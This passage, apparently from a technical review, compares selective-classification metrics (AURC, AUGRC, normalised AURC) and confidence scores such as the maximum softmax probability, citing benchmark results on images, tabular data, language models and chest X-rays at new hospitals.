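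Normalised AURC, which Cattelan and Silva proposed in 2023, corrects this by also dividing by the gap between a random ranking and a perfect one:

$$\frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{\hat r - \text{AURC}^*} = \frac{0.122}{0.235} \approx 0.52.$$

A perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average, whatever the error rate.

Published AURC values are not always comparable, because researchers compute the area differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the range from $1/n$ to 1. This would give 0.191 for the ten predictions, or 0.172 without the division. The same paper tests its classifier on five separate parts of the data, each with its own temperature, and warns that pooling the predictions can therefore give an appreciably different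 AURC from averaging the five values.

The evaluation also needs a convention for tied scores. *ShiftGuard* uses the expected risk under a random order of the tied predictions. In the earlier example, six correct predictions are followed by four tied ones, one of which is an error. The risk at 70% coverage is then 3.6%, instead of 0% or 14% depending on the order of the file.

### Why confident errors dominate the AURC

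Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that the AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. Once the system accepts an error, the error counts in the selective risk at every higher coverage, and it counts most when few other predictions share the denominator. An error at rank $t^*$ adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=t^*}^{n}\frac{1}{t}$$

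to the AURC. The third-placed error in the example adds 0.143, the eighth 0.034 and the tenth 0.010, so a single error accounts for 77% of the total.

A ranking with a better AUROC can therefore have a worse AURC. The table compares the example with two other orderings of seven correct predictions and three errors.

| Ranks of the errors | AUROC | AURC | Risk at 40% coverage | Risk at 70% coverage |
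|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 10 | 0.71 | 0.187 | 25% | 14% |
| 6, 7, 8 | 0.71 | 0.146 | 0% | 29% |
| 5, 7, 8 | 0.67 | 0.166 | 0% | 29% |

The last order has more pairs the wrong way round than the original, but its AURC is lower because its first error comes later.

Traub and colleagues compared the abstention score of Deep Gamblers with the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10. The Deep Gamblers network was more accurate and its score had the higher AUROC, but dropout had the better (lower) AURC. A few confident errors caused this. Only four of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors produced the peaks in its selective risk up to about 27% coverage. Both methods made their most confident errors on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so a few bad labels in a test set may determine which method has the better AURC.

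Jaeger, Lüth and Bungert recommended the AURC as the primary measure in 2022 but joined in this criticism two years later. The criticism is not decisive for every user, though. Someone who automates only the safest 40% of cases would choose either of the other two orders in the table over the original, and both also rank better than the original by AURC. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) still describes the AURC as a holistic measure of ranking. The disagreement is about how much performance at low coverage should count.

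### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, the share of all inputs that are accepted but misclassified. It equals coverage times selective risk. At 70% coverage in the example, selective risk is 1/7 and generalized risk is 1/10. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage.

It follows from the accuracy $a$ and the AUROC. Draw two inputs at random and use the score of the second as the threshold. AUGRC is then the probability that the first input is misclassified and has higher confidence than the second. There are two ways for this to happen:

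- Both predictions are wrong, which has probability $(1-a)^2$, and the first has the higher confidence, which happens half the time.
- The first is wrong and the second is right, which has probability $a(1-a)$, and the error has the higher confidence, which has probability $1 - \text{AUROC}$.

Adding the two gives

$$\text{AUGRC} = a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

In the example, the AUGRC is $0.7 \times 0.3 \times 6/21 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.06 + 0.045 = 0.105$. A perfect ranking would score 0.045 and a random one 0.15. Traub and colleagues also define the AUGRC in words, as the probability that two random inputs are both errors, or that one is an error and has higher confidence than the correct one. That probability is 0.21 here, twice the AUGRC, because it includes both orders in which the two inputs can be drawn.

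AUGRC falls whenever accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same. The first two orders in the table above both score 0.105, and the last scores 0.115. In a large sample, an error in the most confident fraction $c$ of inputs has a weight of $1-c$ in AUGRC and $\ln(1/c)$ in the AURC:

| Position of the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 6.9 | 1.00 |
| Top 1% | 4.6 | 0.99 |
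| Top 10% | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.69 | 0.50 |

AURC weights an error among the most confident 0.1% of predictions ten times as heavily as one in the middle of the ranking, while AUGRC weights it only twice as heavily.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets by both measures. When they used 500 random resamples of each test set, the best three scores differed between the measures on five datasets, and significance tests suggested that the differences were not due to chance in the test data. The ranks changed less on the original test sets, where the best three were the same under both measures on three datasets, and all 13 scores kept their rank on Camelyon, a set of tissue images. On CIFAR-10, however, the abstention score of Deep Gamblers moved from eighth place to third.

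AUGRC adds no information to AUROC when the classifier is fixed. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) compares two scores taken from the same predictor in a study of rare diseases. Because the predictor's accuracy is the same for both scores, the formula above makes AUGRC a decreasing function of AUROC, so the two measures must rank the scores in the same order. The paper therefore does not count AUGRC as independent support for its findings. When choosing a score for an existing classifier, switching from AURC to AUGRC amounts to switching to AUROC. Some researchers now report both AURC and AUGRC, as in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026).

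### When each method has its own errors

Many methods change the classifier as well as the score. Dropout, ensembles and joint training can change which inputs the classifier gets wrong, so each method is tested on its own errors.

Suppose a new training method leaves the ten confidence scores as they were but makes the classifier get the ninth prediction wrong as well:

| Measure | Original | Ninth prediction also wrong | Apparent change |
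|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% | worse |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.83 | better |
| Average precision, errors as positives | 0.68 | 0.88 | better |
| False positive rate, correct predictions as positives | 67% | 25% | better |
| Excess AURC | 0.122 | 0.095 | better |
| Normalised AURC | 0.52 | 0.33 | better |
| AURC | 0.187 | 0.208 | worse |
| AUGRC | 0.105 | 0.120 | worse |

The new system is worse in every practical respect, because it makes the same predictions except for one additional mistake. But the measures meant to isolate ranking all improve, because the extra error has low confidence and is easy to detect.

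*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) concludes that nobody should compare different models by their AUROC or area under the precision-recall curve for error detection. The objection does not apply to most tests of out-of-distribution detection, where the same inputs count as unfamiliar for every model. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) reports that differences between models in the area under the precision-recall curve were typically similar in size to the differences in their classification performance, so a higher area might only reflect more errors. Jaeger and colleagues add that average precision with errors as the positives is typically highest early in training, when the network is least accurate.

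Their solution is to keep the classifier's design and training fixed where possible and to use a measure that also counts the classifier's errors. Galil and colleagues instead compared 523 networks of very different accuracy and chose AUROC, partly because a better AURC may come from either a more accurate classifier or a better ranking. Both arguments are sound, but they concern different questions. AUROC measures how well a network ranks its own errors, while someone choosing between complete systems needs to know how many errors each one lets through. Reporting accuracy with AUROC serves both purposes, and AUGRC can be calculated from the two using the formula above.

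### Estimating the AURC from a sample

The AURC of a test set is only an estimate of the value for the whole population of inputs. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, studied how good this estimate is. They first rewrote the population value as a weighted average loss:

$$\text{AURC} = E\big[-\ln(1 - G(x))\,\ell(f(x), y)\big],$$

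where $G(x)$ is the share of inputs with no more confidence than $x$. The sample version replaces the logarithm with $H_n - H_{n-r}$, where $H_n = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ and $r$ is the rank counted from the least confident prediction. For the confident error in the example, $r = 8$ and the weight is $H_{10} - H_2 \approx 1.43$. Dividing by ten gives the contribution of 0.143 found above. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same form for language models.

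The sample weights are biased because they cannot exceed $H_n$, which is 2.9 for ten predictions and 7.5 for a thousand, while the true weight grows without limit as $G(x)$ approaches 1. Small test sets therefore give too little weight on average to the most confident errors. The bias disappears as the sample grows, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the estimate converges at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$, which shrinks about eightfold with a hundred times as much data. When Zhou and colleagues split test sets of photographs and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024, the estimates moved steadily closer to the full test set's value as the batches grew.

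SELE, the substitute for the AURC that Franc and colleagues proposed, did not improve reliably because it estimates the AUGRC instead. In both SELE and the sum of the generalized risks, each error adds the number of examples that are at least as uncertain as it is. Both averages are 0.12 in the ten-prediction example. This differs from 0.105 only because a plain average counts each error in full at its own threshold, while joining the points with straight lines counts half. More data therefore cannot make SELE converge to the AURC.

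The claim that the AURC is always less than twice SELE also needs a condition. It holds if selective risk never falls as coverage grows. But if the most confident of ten predictions is the only error, SELE is 0.10 and the AURC is 0.29. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, twice SELE usually but not always overestimated the AURC.

They also used the estimates as training losses. Fine-tuning ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with the sample weights above gave an AURC of 6.53%, compared with 6.58% for SELE and 6.65% for the ordinary loss.

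### When the threshold or the costs are known

An average over all thresholds can mislead a user who needs only one threshold. Galil and colleagues compare two ImageNet classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-B/32-SAM. EfficientNet has the higher accuracy and the better AURC, but its accuracy on accepted images never exceeds 95% at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% at every coverage below 50%. A natural measure for a user who needs 95% accuracy is the largest coverage that achieves it. AUGRC would not help this user. It gives more weight than the AURC to high coverages, where EfficientNet does better, so it must also rank EfficientNet higher if the two risk-coverage curves cross only once.

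*Not Just How Much, But Where* notes that a method with lower risk at 50% to 70% coverage can have the better area under the risk-coverage curve and still be the wrong choice at 80% coverage. Users who know the range of coverages they need can average the selective risk over that range alone.

Some comparisons at a single threshold do not depend on the costs. Condessa and colleagues assume only that a rejection never costs more than an error. One rule for rejecting predictions then beats another if it does better in any of these cases:

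- Both reject the same number of predictions, and it accepts more correct ones.
- Both accept the same number of correct predictions, and it rejects more predictions in total.
- Both accept the same number of errors, and it rejects fewer predictions in total.

Another measure is classification quality, the share of inputs for which the system accepts a correct prediction or rejects a wrong one. In the example, it is 70% with no threshold and 80% with a threshold of 0.70.

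All the values computed so far treat every error as equally bad. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a separate penalty to each of 15,000 questions for language models. Language models judged four questions at a time, picking those where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. A correct answer or an appropriate refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses the question's penalty $L$, and a needless refusal loses 2. The model should then answer if its probability of being right is at least $(L-2)/(L+1)$, which is 70% for a penalty of 9 and 97% for a penalty of 99. The paper's measure, UtilityAUC, keeps the answers with the highest confidence scores, replaces the rest with abstentions, and averages the points over every possible cut-off. The result is rescaled so that the worst possible system gets 0 and the best gets 1.

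Among 20 language models, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 61%, but GPT-5 had a slightly higher UtilityAUC (0.735 against 0.730) because it more often refused questions that had no proper answer. The main comparison is weak evidence about confidence scores because Lei and colleagues could not easily obtain the models' internal confidence, so they gave every answer a score of 1 and every refusal a score of 0. The AURC can also weight some errors more heavily than others if the loss $\ell$ does, although most studies count every error as 1.

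## Does any score beat the largest softmax probability?

In independent comparisons, no score has detected errors better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on every network and dataset. Averaging several sets of outputs often helps, as does rescaling the logits of networks whose MSP ranks predictions badly. Both methods still use the largest output as the score, so the improvement comes from better outputs, not a new way of summarising them.

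### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made the maximum softmax probability (MSP) the standard baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They measured how well it separated correct predictions from errors in ordinary networks for images, text and speech.

| Task | Error rate | AUROC | Average MSP of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
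| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 82% | 74% |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 96% | 71% |

The MSP was badly misleading as a probability of being right. Wrong answers on MNIST had an average MSP of 86%, and the same digit classifier gave images of random noise an average of 91%. But correct predictions usually scored higher still, so the MSP was useful for ranking predictions. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score closely related to entropy and got very similar results. They hoped that later research would surpass their baseline.

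### Published scores under equal conditions

Many later papers reported scores that beat the largest softmax probability, usually on a few datasets and against few competitors. Jaeger and colleagues tested several of these scores in a benchmark called FD-Shifts. They kept the network and its training fixed as far as each method allowed, and compared the scores by AURC, where lower is better.

The benchmark used convolutional networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small learned filters, and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. The ViT had already been trained on ImageNet. The six datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), iWildCam (wildlife photographs), CAMELYON (tissue images) and BREEDS (ImageNet photographs).

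Jaeger and colleagues also changed the test images in three ways. They applied 15 types of corruption to the CIFAR images at five strengths, tested known classes on subgroups that were absent from training, and added images from new classes. When testing with new classes, they left out images from known classes that the network had misclassified, so that the result would reflect how well a score recognised the new classes.

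The table gives the AURC for the CNNs. "New" means subgroups that were absent from training.

| Score | iWildCam | iWildCam, new | CAMELYON | CAMELYON, new | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 6.2% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 14.3% | 7.0% | 28.9% |
| MSP averaged over 50 dropout runs | 5.3% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 15.1% | 6.7% | 26.9% |
| Entropy | 6.3% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 14.3% | 7.7% | 30.8% |
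| Largest logit | 9.0% | 8.8% | 1.0% | 14.3% | 8.8% | 31.2% |
| ConfidNet | 14.3% | 14.4% | 0.5% | 13.2% | 7.3% | 29.0% |
| Deep Gamblers, abstention score | 10.1% | 8.9% | 0.4% | 21.8% | 9.0% | 31.1% |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. Some methods did better on individual datasets, but those gains didn't reliably carry over to others. ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers had about half the MSP's AURC on ordinary CAMELYON images, although results on that dataset varied a lot between training runs. But ConfidNet's AURC on iWildCam was more than twice the MSP's, and Deep Gamblers did much worse than the MSP on the new tissue images.

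The "softmax baselines" are two scores, the plain MSP and its average over dropout runs. Neither was always better. Dropout helped the CNNs on most ordinary test sets, but with the ViT it worsened the AURC on the new CAMELYON images from 6.3% to 30.4%. Someone who had to choose one score in advance would do worse than the benchmark's summary suggests.

Networks trained with the Deep Gamblers loss did better when Jaeger and colleagues ranked their predictions by the averaged MSP instead of the abstention score. This combination had the lowest AURC of any CNN method on three of the six ordinary test sets. The result supports the earlier finding that such training improves the classifier more than its extra output improves the ranking.

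Scores from research on unfamiliar inputs helped only in a narrow range of cases. The Mahalanobis distance, tested on the ViT, lowered the AURC from 25.5% to 22.2% when the CIFAR-100 test included new classes from another photo collection. It raised the AURC from 1.4% to 2.1% on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, and from 7.0% to 15.8% on unseen subgroups.

The benchmark also compared an epistemic measure, mutual information, with an aleatoric one, the mean entropy over dropout runs. It tested whether mutual information does better on new classes, where the model lacks knowledge, and mean entropy on ordinary test images. On animals from classes held out of training, the CNN had an AURC of 21.8% with mutual information and 17.5% with mean entropy. Mutual information was also worse when CIFAR-10 networks were tested on house numbers (45.3% against 42.9%), but slightly better when CIFAR-100 networks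 were. Mean entropy usually did better on ordinary test images. Since it often did better on new classes too, these results don't support using a different measure for each kind of failure.

### Rounding can make the MSP look worse than it is

Jaeger and colleagues found that ties caused by rounding affect many comparisons with the MSP. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the MSP rounds to exactly 1 once the largest logit exceeds that of a single competing class by about 17. In 64-bit arithmetic, the gap must reach about 37.

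| Network and dataset | MSP of exactly 1 in 32-bit | AUROC in 32-bit | AUROC in 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| ViT, BREEDS | 52.6% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| ViT, SVHN | 47.2% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 90.1% | 90.3% |

The ViT on CIFAR-10 is right 98.8% of the time and extremely confident, so four fifths of its predictions tie at an MSP of exactly 1, which lowers the AUROC by about 9 points. Some of these predictions must be wrong, because ties among correct predictions alone would not affect the AUROC. If ties count as half, a loss this large requires at least a fifth of the errors to be tied. On CIFAR-100, almost a third of predictions are tied, but the loss is only 0.2 points, presumably because nearly all the tied predictions are correct.

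A loss of 9 points is far larger than most reported improvements over the MSP. For example, ConfidNet's advantage in its own tests was at most about one point. A new score that avoids the softmax could therefore appear to beat the MSP of an accurate network just by avoiding the ties. Converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before the softmax removes most of the problem, and Jaeger and colleagues did this throughout their benchmark. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 also helps, because it shrinks the gaps between them.

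### How much the network matters

The quality of the MSP also varies greatly between networks. Galil and colleagues used it to rank the predictions of 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. ViT-L/16-384, a vision transformer, had the highest AUROC, at 88.5%. One ViT was right on 99% of the images it accepted at 47% coverage, and on 95% at 80% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a highly accurate CNN that had the lowest AUROC, did not reach either accuracy at any coverage.

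A network's training affected its AUROC, as did its design. To isolate the effect of training, Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed in only one part of their training. Knowledge distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher network's outputs, improved the AUROC more than adversarial training or pretraining on a larger dataset did. Distillation often improved the AUROC even when the teacher's own AUROC was lower than the student's.

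Only some training methods produced the best ViTs, and the amount of training data did not explain which ones did. Plex L, a large ViT designed for good uncertainty estimates and pretrained on four billion images, had an AUROC of 87.7%. Eighteen ViTs pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k beat it, including two with only 22 and 36 million parameters. Other ViTs did well with no pretraining.

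Larger and more accurate networks did not always rank better either. AUROC rose with size in one family of networks and fell in another. Most of the 523 networks came from public collections and differed in several ways at once, so one cannot tell from the study what makes a ViT's MSP good. Galil and colleagues tried only two alternatives to the plain MSP, temperature scaling and dropout. Temperature scaling brought the worst families most of the way up to the mediocre ones.

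### Repairing a poor ranking

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, compared many more scores on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They tuned each score on 5,000 labelled images, tested it on the other 45,000, and repeated this for ten random splits. Every score was a function of the logits, so the choice of score did not affect the classifiers' predictions.

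Their best score subtracts the average logit $\bar z$ from each logit, divides by the overall size of the result, and takes the largest value:

$$\kappa(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k - \bar z}{\big(\sum_k |z_k - \bar z|^p\big)^{1/p}}.$$

The labelled images determine the power $p$. A large $p$ makes the denominator depend mainly on the largest logits, so hundreds of very unlikely classes have little influence. Consider two images with 1,000 possible classes:

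| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 7 | 7 |
| Second-largest logit | 3 | 6.5 |
| Each of the other 998 | 0 | −3 |
| MSP | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Normalised largest logit, $p = 5$ | 0.997 | 0.892 |

Image A's top class has no close competitor, but the 998 unlikely classes together take almost half the probability. Image B's top class has one very close competitor, yet B gets the higher MSP. B is the safer prediction if the softmax outputs are accurate. But if the network gives unlikely classes too much probability, A may be safer, and normalising the logits ranks it above B.

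The table compares scores on two networks by normalised AURC, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature fitted in the usual way | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature chosen to minimise AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Normalised largest logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |
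| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalisation cut the normalised AURC by 62% and let the network reach a 2% error rate at 55% coverage. On VGG16, an older and less accurate network, the same score was worse than the MSP, and none of the alternatives was noticeably better than the MSP.

Most networks resembled EfficientNet-V2-XL. Normalisation gave a clear gain on 58 of the 84 networks (69%), and no method gave a clear gain on the other 26. The average gain was 0.069. This counts networks without a clear gain as zero, because a user who checks the labelled images can go back to the MSP. Keeping the MSP and choosing its temperature to minimise the AURC gave an average gain of 0.058, about five sixths as much.

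These repairs need little data. Fewer than 500 labelled images, or fewer than one for every two classes, were enough to tune the normalised score on ImageNet. After the repair, more accurate networks almost always had better AURC, so the apparent trade-off between accuracy and good confidence scores largely disappeared.

The gains carried over to corrupted and newly collected images, although Cattelan and Silva tuned the score only on ordinary ones. They measured coverage, the share of images ResNet-50 could accept while keeping its original accuracy of 81%. Normalisation raised coverage from 52% to 59% at the second of five corruption levels, and from 76% to 79% on ImageNetV2, the newly collected test set.

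Networks whose MSP ranked predictions badly tended to be underconfident. Cattelan and Silva suspect that label smoothing and mixup are the cause, but they did not test this by retraining networks. Zhu and colleagues had already found that both techniques harm error detection.

### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from photographs. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tables of data, from areas such as finance and medicine. They divided each method's error rate by that of always predicting the commonest class, so a value of 1 means that the system is no better than this simple guess. For datasets with more than two classes, the averages for the two best and two worst methods were:

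| Method | 99% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, averaged MSP | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| One network, MSP | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| SELE | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| Loss regression | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The ensemble ranked first at every coverage, and the ordinary MSP had the second-lowest average error. But at each coverage, at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from the ensemble. This casts doubt on claims that a particular method is superior, though it doesn't prove that the methods are equally good.

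SELE and loss regression are the two learned scores from Franc and colleagues, who found that SELE beat the largest class probability on most of their datasets. In this benchmark, both methods trained the classifier on only half of the training data and the score on the other half. The resulting weaker classifier probably explains why they were already behind at 99% coverage, where the score hardly matters. But loss regression did not improve at all when it rejected 30% of inputs, so it also ranked inputs poorly.

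Pugnana and colleagues also used SGR, Geifman and El-Yaniv's search for a threshold, to set limits on the error rate. When the limit was strictest, the average error rate with loss regression was almost three times as high as allowed. One likely reason is that SGR returns the last threshold it tried even if that threshold failed.

The methods differed more clearly in how they treated rare classes. On seven two-class datasets where the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the examples, most methods rejected a disproportionate number of examples from the rarer class. For 11 of the 18 methods, the rarer class's share of accepted cases at 70% coverage was less than half its share of the whole dataset. Two methods designed for unbalanced classes kept that share roughly constant, which could matter more to a hospital or a bank than a slightly lower error rate.

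### Does changing the input reveal more?

Another approach is to alter the image slightly and check whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, rotated each image by two degrees, brightened it, raised its contrast, blurred it, added faint noise and compressed it. Their consistency score is high when the predicted class stays the same and its confidence barely changes.

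| Networks | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, consistency |
|---|---|---|
| CNNs with only the last layer trained on the task | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformers trained the same way | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks fully trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 |

On average, the consistency score was worse than the MSP for every type of network, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute for the CNNs in the first row.

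Kalita and Singh explain this with a short proof. Call the gap between the top two logits the margin. For the predicted class to change, the top logit's fall and a competitor's rise must together at least equal the margin. If $\Delta$ is the list of changes in all the logits, the fall and the rise can add up to at most $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$, where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A changed prediction therefore requires

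$$\text{margin} \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

For example, with a margin of 3, the top logit could fall by 1.5 while the competing logit rises by 1.5, which gives $\lVert\Delta\rVert \approx 2.12$.

The margin is already known from the unaltered image, so a changed label can add information only if the logits of wrong predictions move further than those of correct predictions with the same margin. Kalita and Singh sorted the images into ten groups by margin. Within a group, the logits of correct and wrong predictions moved by about the same amount, and the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

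A wrong prediction can be very stable. On a set of retinal scans, one network was right 63% of the time but kept its prediction under 91% of the alterations. The consistency test also failed on confident errors, where it would have been most useful. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, the share of alterations that left the label unchanged had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the margin.

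Noisy images were an exception. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. But when Kalita and Singh combined consistency with the usual confidence scores and fitted the combination on clean images, the combination gained only 0.009 on noisy ones, and larger gains required labelled examples with similar noise. Consistency also helped with images that an attacker had altered to make the network confidently wrong.

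### Beating entropy is not the same as beating the MSP

Some studies report an improvement over entropy, which is often easier to beat than the MSP. Entropy did worse than the MSP on both ImageNet networks in Cattelan and Silva's table. In Kalita and Singh's tests on CNNs, entropy had an AUROC of 0.870 and the MSP had 0.876, although entropy did slightly better on the retinal scans. Jaeger and colleagues found no general advantage for entropy, with or without dropout. In Pugnana and colleagues' benchmark, an ensemble scored by entropy did significantly worse than the best methods in at least one comparison, while an ensemble scored by its averaged MSP always ranked first.

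Galil and colleagues report that using 30 dropout runs consistently lowered the AUROC of ImageNet networks. But they scored the dropout runs by entropy and the ordinary networks by the MSP, so the decrease could come from the dropout, the entropy or both.

An example from image segmentation, which labels every part of a picture, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a model that estimates the probability that a region is entirely mislabelled, then tested an additional failure score. When the system kept 90% of regions, the new score let through fewer failures than the entropy of the original estimate in all 12 comparisons. But it showed no clear advantage over ranking regions by the original estimate itself.

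Entropy is a poor reference here because it is low when the predicted chance of failure is near either 0% or 100%. A region with a 95% chance of failure has an entropy of 0.20 nats and one with a 30% chance has 0.61, so a system that accepts low-entropy regions first would accept the worse region before the better one.

### Do ensembles rank better or classify better?

An ensemble can reduce the errors among accepted predictions by making fewer errors overall or by ranking its predictions better. Separating the two effects requires keeping the predictions fixed and averaging only the scores.

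Two results come close to this test, and both show that averaging can improve the ranking. Geifman and colleagues averaged over saved copies of a network without changing its predictions. Kalita and Singh averaged the confidence over flipped and slightly shifted versions of each image. On fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, this raised the AUROC from the MSP's 0.920 to 0.939, and no other score based on altered images beat the MSP there. In another group of 13 networks, the same kind of averaging only matched the MSP.

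In the large benchmarks, more of the advantage seems to come from better classification. On datasets with more than two classes, the ensemble's error rate in Pugnana and colleagues' study was about 8% lower, in relative terms, than a single network's at both 99% and 70% coverage. Since almost nothing is rejected at 99% coverage, the gain there must come mostly from accuracy. If the ensemble had also ranked its predictions much better, its lead should have grown as it rejected more. On datasets with two classes it had no clear lead, with a relative error of 0.365 at 70% coverage against 0.363 for the single network.

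FD-Shifts shows a similar pattern for dropout. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet separated its errors from its correct predictions better than averaged dropout did, but dropout had the lower AURC because it made the classifier more accurate. Cattelan and Silva left ensembles out of their comparison partly because several earlier studies had concluded that ensembles may simply be better classifiers.

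The most recent benchmark is consistent with this explanation but does not test it directly. In *probly*, published in November 2026, Hofman and colleagues adapted ResNet-50 networks to ImageNet and averaged the results over three runs. A single network was highly competitive. Some of the methods that beat it represent uncertainty with a probability distribution and others with a set of plausible distributions, but Hofman and colleagues attribute their success mainly to the underlying ensemble. They measured the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate, which rises with better classification as well as better ranking. They also scored the standard ensemble by entropy rather than by its averaged MSP, which may have understated its performance.

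In their experiments on choosing which CIFAR-10 images to label next, ensembles did better than a single network that selected the images it classified with the least confidence. But ensembles trained on randomly chosen images matched that network, so most of the ensembles' advantage came from more accurate predictions. Training one network on ImageNet took about 3 hours of computation, compared with 25 for an ensemble of ten. If most of the gain is in accuracy, a larger or better-trained single network may achieve it with less computation.

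## Do the scores still work on changed data, under attack and in language models?

Most of the comparisons so far used test images from the same source as the training images. FD-Shifts also included changed images, but it measured only how well scores rank predictions. A working system also needs a threshold, and one chosen on old data can fail on new data even if the ranking is still good.

### Why a threshold loses its guarantee

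The classifier in the earlier example has four groups of inputs, A to D, in order of increasing error rate. The system accepts groups A and B. The table shows what happens if the mix of inputs changes, or if the classifier makes more errors in every group.

| Data | Group A | Group B | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% of inputs, 2% wrong | 30% of inputs, 10% wrong | 5.4% |
| Different mix | 10% of inputs, 2% wrong | 60% of inputs, 10% wrong | 8.9% |
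| Higher error rates | 40% of inputs, 4% wrong | 30% of inputs, 20% wrong | 10.9% |

If C and D remain the worst groups, the score still ranks the inputs perfectly in every row. But the error rate, which was within the 6% limit on the original data, exceeds it in both other cases. Coverage stays at 70%, so counting abstentions would not reveal the problem. SGR and the later methods for choosing a threshold guarantee an error rate only for the population that the labelled sample came from.

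If only the mix has changed, unlabelled inputs from the new source are enough to correct the estimate, because they show the new share of each group. Weighting the old error rates by those shares gives 8.9%. If the error rates have changed, somebody has to label new cases. Checking one threshold fixed in advance takes fairly few labels. If a random sample of 59 accepted predictions contains no errors, the error rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. If the sample contains one error, it must include 93 predictions to support the same conclusion.

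### A classifier at a new hospital

A November 2026 study of chest X-rays shows how differently rankings and thresholds can behave. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, the networks decided separately whether each of up to 12 findings was present.

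The networks still ranked X-rays well. For DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, the average AUROC for recognising findings fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. On the findings that NIH and Hanoi shared, the average rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because the Hanoi labels were cleaner. Five radiologists had agreed on them, whereas the NIH labels came from automatic searches of written reports.

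The thresholds chosen at NIH transferred much less well. Sensitivity is the share of X-rays with a finding that the network flags:

| Finding | Network | New site | Sensitivity at NIH | Sensitivity at new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | DenseNet-121 | Stanford | 42.4% | 0.8% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | DenseNet-121 | Stanford | 40.9% | 13.6% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | ViT-B/16 | Stanford | 49.5% | 70.0% |
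| Fibrosis (scarring) | ViT-B/16 | Hanoi | 20.2% | 44.7% |

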